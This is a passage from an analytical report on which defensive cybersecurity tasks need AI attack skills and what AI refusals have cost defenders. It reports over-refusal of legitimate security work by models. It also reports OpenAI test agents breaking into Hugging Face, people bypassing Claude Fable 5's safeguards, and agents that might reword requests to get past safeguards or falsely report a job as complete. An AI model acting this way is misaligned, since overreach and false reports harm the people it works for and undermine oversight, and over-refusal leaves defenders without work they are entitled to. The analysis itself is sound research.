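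The model still had the knowledge, and further training could largely restore the harmful answers. When the researchers tried the same technique on factual knowledge, they could not remove it cleanly. The parameters they had identified using only malware requests also affected hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This suggests that the technique had disrupted a general mechanism for writing harmful answers rather than a store of facts about malware.

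This is good evidence that a model can lose much of its ability to produce harmful material and still recognise requests for it. It also suggests that a developer who wants to preserve recognition should block production without removing the underlying knowledge. That is less secure than removing the knowledge, because anyone who restores the ability to produce harmful material gets the knowledge as well. The altered models also became more cautious and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. An assistant with the same side effect might understand the file on the hospital's server and still decline to discuss it.

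Recognising a harmful request is also easier than recognising an attack, because a person asking for malware usually has to say what it should do, whereas an attacker sending it to a hospital tries to disguise it. Orgad and colleagues studied requests, as did Lee and colleagues, so neither study shows how well an altered model would detect a disguised program.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

Much everyday detection requires no offensive skill. Antivirus software can compare a file with signatures, which are stored patterns from malware that somebody has already analysed. Anomaly detection doesn't need an example of an attack, because it raises an alarm when activity differs from a record of what is normal, for example when a server that normally exchanges data only with other machines in the hospital starts sending patient records abroad.

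Small classifiers can do similar work with text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used one to help remove documents related to biological threats from training data. The filter first searched for blocked terms such as "pathogen", then passed the documents that contained them to the classifier. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. It can sort hazardous documents from harmless ones but can't write either kind. Similarly, the Perspective API can identify toxic comments but can't write them.

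People needed hazardous material to train these classifiers, but a developer could keep that material away from the model the public uses, train a separate detector on it, and give the detector to defenders. Defenders could then still recognise some attacks, and nobody would be given a system that can produce one.

The weakness of such detectors is that they may classify text by resemblance. Token Inoculation scores a sentence by how closely its wording resembles two lists of keywords. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it flags a sentence about how immune cells control Epstein-Barr virus, which is information a doctor would want.

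Resemblance also helps most with familiar attacks. A signature can't match a program that nobody has analysed, unless the program reuses old parts. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, but only if the attack looks unusual, and it also raises alarms about harmless changes such as a new backup schedule. Somebody has to decide which alarms matter, which is easier if they know what an attacker could gain from the unusual behaviour. A system without that knowledge may report an alarm correctly but be unable to interpret it. None of these studies tested a model with its knowledge removed on a kind of attack that was new to it, where withholding would probably harm defenders most.

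Once analysts have studied a new attack, they can help others recognise it by circulating a signature or describing the attack in an AI system's prompt. A model can often use information in its prompt that was missing from its training. The first hospital hit by ordinary malware can thus warn the others, but the warning would be much less useful if an AI adversary wrote a substantially different program for each hospital.

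## Cybersecurity: which defensive tasks need attack skills

A malicious program that nobody can recognise still has to get into a hospital's network. It may get in through a flaw in the hospital's software, and defenders who know about the flaw can fix it before the program arrives. Finding the flaw usually takes much more offensive skill than fixing it.

### Ranking the tasks

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, an *exploit* is a working method of using it, and a *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw. The ranking below is a rough judgement, and attack skills would probably help a little with some of the lower-ranked tasks too.

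| Defensive task | Need for offensive skill | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding unknown flaws | High | The searcher looks for situations the programmer did not expect, as an attacker does |
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable | High | The proof is an attack, or most of one |
| Testing one's own network by trying to break in | High | The tester does an intruder's work with permission |
| Checking that a patch works | Medium | The checker needs a way to trigger the flaw, and preferably several |
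| Patching a known flaw | Low | Somebody else has found the flaw, and the programmer mostly needs to understand the code |
| Moving to a memory-safe language | Low | The language rules out a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has found |
| Controlling who can log in and what they can reach | Low | The limits hold however the intruder got in |
| Keeping backups | Very low | The hospital can restore its data after almost any attack |

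Much of the lower half is ordinary good practice. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its work with a restricted model, advises organisations to harden default settings, require more than a password to log in, and keep full logs. These measures help even when a patch comes late.

Patching doesn't seem to need a restricted model either. According to the same update, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic says such models can also find many flaws, but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

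### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. They found 54 of these and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average patch took 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

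The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, and 11 patches. *SoK*, a detailed study of the final (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 25, of which the teams patched 12. DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for using their systems on important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

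DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any accepted proof of a flaw, patch, verdict on a bug report, or bundle of these as a success, so $152 is not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That overestimates what one system would cost, because seven teams were working on the same flaws.

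Some of the planted flaws could be found without a model that understands attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, a gain the researchers attribute mainly to language models. Some of these 22 could be reached only through a correctly structured file, such as a PDF or spreadsheet, which random changes almost never produce.

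So if developers had withheld flaw-finding skill from every language model, defenders in this competition might have lost the ability to find about a third of the planted flaws, but they could still have found most of the rest. The comparison favours the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on the parts of each program that contained flaws. The organisers had also made many of the flaws in C programs easy to find, because they wanted to test patching rather than flaw-finding.

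Memory-safe languages would have prevented some of the flaws but not all. They stop a program from reading or writing outside its own memory, but 23 of the 63 flaws were in programs written in Java, which is memory-safe. Several of those flaws let an input make the program loop endlessly or access files it should not have.

### What a working demonstration adds

Suppose the hospital's records program crashes whenever somebody opens a particular file. A programmer who has the file can reproduce the crash, trace its cause, and open the file again to check the repair. Working only from a written description of the problem, the programmer may change the wrong line and never find out.

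Teams in the DARPA final had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave. Such an input is easier to produce than an exploit, because it doesn't have to show that an intruder could take control. All seven systems based patches on such inputs. Three also tried to patch flaws without one, but they limited how many of these patches they submitted and held them back until late, because wrong patches lost them points. No system patched four flaws planted in a library for PDF files, because none managed to trigger them.

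Patching a flaw doesn't always require demonstrating it. Of the 11 patches for real flaws that DARPA reported, three came without a demonstration. In another program, the same mistake was planted five times in one long function, and some systems that had triggered one instance also fixed the others.

Patching agents can still write bad patches when they have a working demonstration of the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents, both using the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a demonstration of every planted flaw. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others closed one route to the flaw but left a second one open. The more accurate competitors tended to test each patch against several demonstrations, run a fuzzer on the repaired program, or have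 a model criticise the patch. The first two methods amount to attacking one's own repair, so checking a patch requires more attack skill than writing one.

Full exploits help defenders decide what to repair first. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how OpenAI used the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones, servers and supercomputers, in October 2026. AI agents found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours, far more than people could review. Other agents triggered 1,724 of them. A third group tried to turn the most promising ones into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and succeeded for 948 distinct flaws. The run cost about $1.21 million.

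The maintainers of open-source software could then start with flaws that had been shown to matter. But the exploits also needed checking. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of the agents' 200 claimed successes exploited an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. If a maintainer had used one of those 20 to test a patch for the assigned flaw, the exploit would still have worked, and the maintainer might have thought the patch had failed.

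Some maintainers do value reports of this kind. One quoted in *From the maintainers*, by the security company Trail of Bits, said that a project the company runs with OpenAI had found nine new flaws in four days in code that others had already audited repeatedly. The reports included correct instructions for reproducing each flaw, and the maintainer rated them above all others received that year. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so this praise may not be typical.

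### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong attack skills, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic says these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Two outside sources provide later results to compare with those claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's ledger tracking the progress of its open-source findings. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports what happened to flaws that OpenAI found in Firefox.

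| Search | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Origin of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla, in Firefox, with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 | Mozilla's results, reported by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, in open-source projects, by 2 November | 37,966, mostly unchecked | 217 | Anthropic's ledger, analysed by VulnCheck |
| OpenAI, in the Linux kernel, after 10 days | 948 with working exploits | 61 | OpenAI, reported by Help Net Security |
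| OpenAI, in Firefox, with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 of high severity | 81 | OpenAI, reported by ITPro |

Attack skill has helped Firefox. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, and fixed them all. Elsewhere, fixes lag far behind findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that Anthropic's ledger showed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Over the next two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

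The figure of 217 is probably too low. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who does this counting, has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and Anthropic says some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But even several times as many fixes would be a small fraction of the findings.

It is also unclear how many of the findings are real. By May, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were genuine, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By November, Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of checked findings were genuine. Garrity doubts this, because it is hard to reconcile with the 419 findings that Anthropic has withdrawn and the more than 1,600 it has marked as duplicates. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it isn't entirely disinterested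 either. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. One project can't establish the rate for a thousand, but curl's maintainer has no stake in the model's reputation.

There are too few people to handle the flaws that AI finds. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic said in October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic now lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which moves that work to people who are often volunteers. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

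OpenAI's figures also need careful reading. MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the company's claim that an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, "contributed to" fixing more than 3,000 flaws. That could mean finding the flaw, writing the patch, or something smaller. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the firm's collaboration with OpenAI found hundreds of bugs in its first week. It also led to 51 filed issues and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects that week, but a proposed change protects users only after a maintainer accepts it.

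The Linux results look better than the table suggests, because 10 days is little time. Another 43 flaws had patches waiting to be included, and maintainers were discussing 299 more. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a newer restricted model that the company says is better at finding flaws. At the moment, though, open-source maintainers who are already months behind would gain more from accurate patches and from knowing which reports to ignore than from better flaw-finding. Attack skill can help them sort the reports, as it did on the Linux kernel. Organisations with staff to repair their own code, like Mozilla, lose much more than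 these maintainers do if a developer withholds attack skill.

### The delay between discovery and repair

Finding a flaw can temporarily make people less safe. Somebody has to report it, a maintainer has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. The patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. Security researcher Himanshu Anand says AI can turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) reports. OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able to write exploits once a flaw is public, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. A hospital that needs a month to test and install an update is exposed for that month to attackers who could not have found the flaw themselves.

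HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, paused its programme for open-source software in March 2026 because maintainers could not keep up. According to Google figures cited by ITPro, monthly disclosures more than doubled during 2026, and the number of exploited flaws rose similarly. Attackers may be learning from the disclosures or using AI to find flaws of their own. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but timely patches could also have kept the number low.

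The case for having defenders search for flaws depends largely on whether attackers would find the same ones anyway. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the flaws. If several people with good tools tend to find the same flaw, it won't stay secret just because defenders don't look for it. PHP's maintainers and several companies also prepared protections before disclosing anything, which reduces the risk to websites that update late.

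Developers can avoid most of the delay by searching their own code before they release it. At that stage no user has the faulty version, and attackers learn nothing useful from the repair. Similarly, in some tasks in the DARPA final, systems examined a newly submitted change instead of a whole program. Of the 22 flaws that the AI systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 were in such changes, perhaps because the systems knew where to look. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to eventually make software far more secure in this way, though it accepts that the period before then is risky.

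This gives defenders an advantage that attackers can't copy, because developers can usually check the code before an attacker sees it. But developers need a model that can find the flaws. The advantage also doesn't extend to a hospital scanner running ten-year-old software that its manufacturer no longer updates. The hospital has to rely on the defenses in the lower half of the table, by keeping the scanner off the internet and limiting who can reach it.

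### The 2013 controls on "intrusion software"

Governments have tried to restrict attack tools before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use technology. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that Britain and France wanted to stop Western companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures and then either extracts data or makes a program run external instructions.

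The controls applied to products for working with intrusion software, such as the toolkits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies, and to technology for developing it. They did not apply to the intrusion software itself. Exporters would need a government licence, a lighter restriction than a ban.

In May 2015, the United States proposed its own version. The Commerce Department said it would require licences for commercial network-testing tools, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or even shared with a foreign national. Security companies including Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition also covered ordinary protective software, which alters other programs in similar ways. Researchers said the rules would make it harder to share demonstrations that a flaw is real. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar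 Arrangement* (2017) raised a further worry about the tools researchers share to study and dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

These objections fit the ranking. Researchers feared that the work of finding flaws, proving they are real and testing networks would suffer. In these tasks, a defender's tools are hard to tell from an attacker's.

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and after a failed attempt in 2016 the United States persuaded the other members to amend the controls in December 2017. They narrowed the software control to products "specially designed" for the command and control of intrusion software, and exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Whether an exploit can cross a border freely therefore depends on why it is being shared. Hinck points out that the amendments left some doubt about legitimate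 tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response. The later American rule also broadly allows exports for network testing, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

The harm to defence was largely a prediction. According to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), commenters gave the American government hypothetical scenarios of research the rule would discourage. Even after the amendments, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator told CyberScoop only that the controls "could have had a negative impact" on legitimate work. The United States never put its 2015 proposal into force, so nobody could measure its effects there. The European Union had listed intrusion software since 2015, so researchers had two years to look for real damage, but Hinck's history of the dispute records no count of delayed reports or abandoned research from that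 period.

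## Cybersecurity: what refusals have cost defenders

Nobody counted the research that the intrusion-software controls discouraged. Refusals by AI models are easier to count because each one is a written response. Many are *over-refusals*, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one.

A refusal might cause an analyst to lose ten seconds rewording the question or a night taking the program apart by hand, so counting refusals doesn't measure harm. Researchers counted refusals at a student competition in one study and compared models with and without their refusals in another, but neither study covered a real attack. The best-documented case from a real attack is Hugging Face's response to the intrusion of July 2026.

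### Refusals at a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students keep live computer systems running while professionals attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help that the student defenders wrote to AI models. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

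The models refused most often when students asked about system hardening (configuring a system to make it harder to break into), at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%, vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. No model refused a request about analysing logs. The figure for hardening is odd, because that work needs little offensive skill and refusing to help with it prevents few attacks. It may also rest on very few requests. The paper's text doesn't give the size of each category, and seven refusals out of 16 requests would produce 43.8%.

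The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any one of a set list of phrases. Some of these, such as "I'm unable to", usually signal a refusal, but others, such as "potentially malicious", could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The reported refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore be too high.

To check the method, three of the researchers read 200 answers, half of which the phrase search had flagged as refusals. By majority vote, they judged only 35% of the 200 to be refusals. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits, but the overall rate may not be one. Their figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals, while five of the 100 unflagged ones were. In the full set, the search left almost nine-tenths of the answers unflagged. If 5% of those were also refusals, they would roughly offset the wrongly flagged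 answers, and the true rate would still be about 12%.

That total includes answers that told the student to consult a professional or gave only generic guidance. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale AI's website, calls every answer in the total an outright refusal, which makes the result sound worse than it is.

The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that contained a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, and 11.6% of the rest. The students who mentioned permission may have asked for riskier things, so the researchers had those requests rewritten without the statements of permission, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the sample is small. Judging from the published percentages, only about 130 requests mentioned permission,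 so the rewriting prevented about 11 refusals. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests that combined a statement of permission with attack vocabulary, seems to be based on about ten requests.

Some of those refusals may also have been reasonable. One student, preparing a competition try-out, asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama 3.3 refused, then helped when the request was slightly reworded. The study counts every request as legitimate defence, but a human expert might have hesitated over this one too. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make false ones.

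The models seem to have reacted to what a request was about more than to individual words, though the researchers also blame vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. But only about one request in 20 contained such a term, so roughly seven-eighths of the refusals came from requests without one. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from attack terms and statements of permission, their predictions scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning scored 0.83.

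The study is good evidence that models refused legitimate defenders fairly often, but it doesn't show how the refusals affected the defence. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper gives no result. The percentages also don't describe what a defender would meet now, because the models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them and changed their safeguards.

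### The same models without their refusals

A refusal rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers that a guarded model does give. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Refusal* using *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. They compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, each with around 30 billion parameters, to published copies that someone had modified to weaken their refusals.

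The models had to determine whether a piece of code contained a flaw, classify the flaw, locate the faulty lines and, in Gemma's case, write a patch. The researchers worded each task three ways: as an ordinary code review, as a security review with permission to inspect the code, and in professional security vocabulary.

Refusals hardly mattered on the diagnostic tasks. Both versions of Gemma gave a usable answer about 97% of the time. Intact Gemma was slightly better than the altered copy at spotting flaws (58.4% against 57.2%) and at classifying them (19.3% against 18.5%). Its lead in classification came entirely from the ordinary wording, where it scored 23% against 18%. Intact Qwen was slightly worse than its altered copy at both tasks, so the advantage is specific to Gemma rather than a general effect of refusals.

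The altered copies of both models were better than the intact versions at finding the faulty line. In the larger of two tests, altered Gemma's first guess was right 10.1% of the time and intact Gemma's 9.0%. Altered Qwen's was right 7.0% of the time and intact Qwen's 4.1%. Either version would help a maintainer little, since even the best one was wrong about nine times in ten. When Gemma had to find the underlying cause of a flaw, the intact version's first guess was right slightly more often, but the altered copy's answers overlapped a little more with the correct region.

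The largest differences came in repair. The researchers gave both versions of Gemma 59 real flaws in Java programs, each in all three wordings, and put every patch through a series of tests. The table shows how many patches survived each stage:

| Stage | Intact, all wordings (177 tasks) | Altered, all wordings (177 tasks) | Intact, ordinary wording (59 tasks) | Altered, ordinary wording (59 tasks) |
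| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer contains a usable patch | 53 | 120 | 32 | 40 |
| The patch applies to the program | 44 | 115 | 29 | 38 |
| The patched program compiles | 16 | 58 | 11 | 19 |
| The known attack no longer works | 3 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| The program also passes its other tests | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The altered copy produced more than twice as many usable patches as the intact model, but only six of its 177 attempts fully repaired the flaw, compared with two for the intact model. Those numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. With ordinary wording, the intact model did slightly better, as it also did in other programming languages. It fully repaired six of 71 Python flaws to the altered copy's five, and seven of 65 C and C++ flaws to the altered copy's four. The final tests differed between languages, but in total the intact model repaired 15 of the 195 flaws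 and the altered copy repaired ten.

Weakening Gemma's refusals made it less sensitive to how the job was described, but no better at repairing code. Across the same 59 Java flaws, intact Gemma produced 32 usable patches with ordinary wording, 13 when the prompt mentioned permission, and eight when it used security vocabulary. None of the 21 patches from the permission and security prompts passed the last two stages. Some of the missing patches may have been badly formatted answers rather than refusals, because the test for a usable patch doesn't separate the two.

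Li and colleagues caution that this is not "a perfectly isolated causal alignment intervention". The altered copies may differ from the originals in other skills as well as in refusals. The researchers also left out safeguard classifiers, which do much of the blocking on commercial services. The study therefore provides some evidence of how refusal training affects open-weight models, but very little about the services that most defenders use.

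### The response to the Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's security team had more than 17,000 logged events to analyze. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading models through their developers' commercial services. The requests included large volumes of real attack commands and tools, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. AI agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

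Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had failed, and early accounts differed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, described one model from an American company, while CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* referred to leading American models. Hugging Face's later technical account identifies them as "Claude Opus and Fable", both made by Anthropic, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*. The technical account also says the models refused "a large part" of the work.

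PromptArmor, a security company, identifies the Opus model as Opus 5. This is probably a mistake, because Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It is unclear whether any OpenAI model refused. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, assumes that one did but notes that Hugging Face named only Anthropic.

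Several commentators have overstated what GLM-5.2 did. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter essay from DeepLearning.AI, describes closed models as failing to defend against the attack and an open one as assisting the defence. Hugging Face says that AI also helped it notice the intrusion, but mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with analysing the logs. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the model mostly helped to investigate after the fact. It cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the later investigations closely and saw no evidence that open models provided significant real-time defence. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and contained it very quickly as a result. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a team that learns which credentials an intruder holds can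 cancel them.

The refusals delayed Hugging Face, which had to give up on the commercial models, set up GLM-5.2 and start again. The disclosure gives no figure for the delay. Part of the response didn't depend on any model. Rob T. Lee writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the responders could not tell scattered test code from real malicious tools.

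Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because hosting AI models is its business. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether smaller organisations without such powerful machines could do the same. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small desktop AI computers at moderate cost. That may be true, but a hospital would still need someone who could set it up during an attack. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident for security chiefs, advises organisations to test an open-weight model in advance, because he doesn't consider an exception process a fallback. Hugging Face gives similar advice, partly because running a model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

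### Earlier complaints about Claude Fable 5

Security researchers complained that Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless work such as reading security material and writing defensive code, according to June 2026 TechCrunch reporting cited by Li and colleagues. The complaints show that some defenders were annoyed, but not how many requests were blocked or what anyone lost.

Refusal counts might also understate the problem. According to CNA, Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model. An analyst might then get an answer that looks normal but is worse than the newer model could have given.

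Anthropic also faced pressure to prevent misuse. According to Forlini, the US government used export controls that same month to block distribution of Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after reports that people had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. Those safeguards may have stopped too many defenders and too few attackers, because a user who wants to read a security article usually asks once, while an attacker has a reason to keep trying.

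Some defenders worry more about failing to foresee what attackers will soon be able to do than about individual refusals. One security researcher, quoted anonymously in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), uses the leading models to track how skills such as persuasion and finding flaws are developing. He fears that restricted access will leave defenders with fewer ways to do this. Anticipating attacks is the task for which a model's attack skill matters most, but his worry is about the future, and he gives no example of an attack that defenders missed.

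### What people concluded from the incident

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American developers have no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models already do. He also said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) traces this claim to one developer, and nobody appears to have checked it.

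Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that during an incident, defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious material. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. His company's business depends on open models. Its disclosure is more moderate: "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

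OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face *trusted access*, which provides vetted users with a less restricted version of a model than the public one. Delangue praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately respond when CNA asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work. It loosened its restrictions for verified defenders in October, though it is unclear whether the incident influenced that decision.

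Sacks's argument is strongest for tasks that GLM-5.2 does well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, which tested the model, called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the level of the leading commercial models. People on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks. If attackers can get that help anyway, an American developer that refuses the same task stops few of them and inconveniences every defender who depends on its model. The argument doesn't extend to tasks that only the most capable models can do, such as building hundreds of working Linux kernel exploits in one run. Refusing those tasks may still keep the capability from attackers who have no other source.

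Hugging Face had a suitable open-weight model available in this incident, but defenders may not always have one. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, imagines that the United States had banned Chinese models. Hugging Face would then have had only the American models it first tried. Another open-weight model might have worked, but the company would have had to find and test one while the intruder's credentials might still have been valid.

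### Errors and unavoidable refusals

Some refusals are plainly mistakes. The 59 Java flaws were no more dangerous when Li and colleagues described them in security vocabulary, yet intact Gemma produced only a quarter as many usable patches. Campbell and colleagues recommend that developers collect wrongly refused requests and train the model to answer them, which would not help attackers much. The earlier experiments on virology questions suggest that better training can reduce such mistakes.

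However, even a better classifier can't remove every wrong refusal without also helping some attackers. Suppose the hospital's analyst and the person who wrote the malware each submit the same file and ask how a defender could detect it. The analyst wants to find other copies, and the attacker wants to know what to change to evade detection. A classifier that reads only the file and the question can't tell them apart, so it must either block both or help both.

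Information about the person asking could separate defenders from attackers, but people can lie about themselves in a prompt. CNA reports that in recent AI-assisted breaches, attackers tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defence. There is therefore good reason for a model to give little weight to a typed claim of permission. There is less reason to treat the claim as grounds for suspicion, as the models at the student competition seem to have done. Campbell and colleagues argue that systems should be able to verify authorisation, which means that the developer has to check who its users are.

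Hugging Face probably ran into both avoidable and unavoidable refusals. A list of the credentials an intruder touched, in order, is of little use in a new attack, so a safeguard that judged the answer instead of the raw logs could have allowed it. Reverse-engineering the intruder's exploit is harder to allow. In its technical account, Hugging Face complains that the safeguards treated this the same as launching an exploit. The two are different, but a clear explanation of how an exploit works would also help someone who had a copy and wanted to use it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the blocked analysis was of each kind.

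Developers may also accept more over-refusal as their models improve. When a model can do more damage, allowing a dangerous request is worse, so a cautious developer will block more of the requests it is unsure about. OpenAI's tighter limits on GPT-6.2 Astra fit this pattern. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer requests in doubt, but the developer might use the improvement to block more attackers rather than to refuse fewer defenders.

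### When the defender is an AI agent

A person who meets a refusal can reword the request, try another model or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent loses these options. It may stop, or it may skip the refused step and report that the job is complete while the system is still exposed. The researchers didn't test this on any agents. But if an agent had to investigate an intrusion, analyse the malware and harden the server, and met refusals as often as the students did, it would complete all three steps only about 30% of the time, assuming each refusal was independent of the others.

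Current agents may do much better or worse than that, because the rates come from old models and categories of unknown size. But an agent would normally be told it is authorised to defend the network. In the competition, models refused more often when prompts included such statements, and in *Beyond Refusal* a similar statement cut intact Gemma's usable patches by more than half.

When a request is refused, engineers can give an agent some of the options a person would have, the simplest being to reword the request and try again. But an agent that keeps rewording until something gets through is doing what attackers do to get round safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already shown what can happen when a system treats a restriction as an obstacle. A developer that isn't sure its agents are aligned has good reason to train that habit out of them.

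Giving the agent a second model to use when the first refuses is safer, provided somebody has tested the second model beforehand. Hugging Face had AI agents to analyse its logs, but its security team still had to find a model that would do the work. An agent could also call a person whenever a model refuses, but that works only if somebody answers in time, and the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

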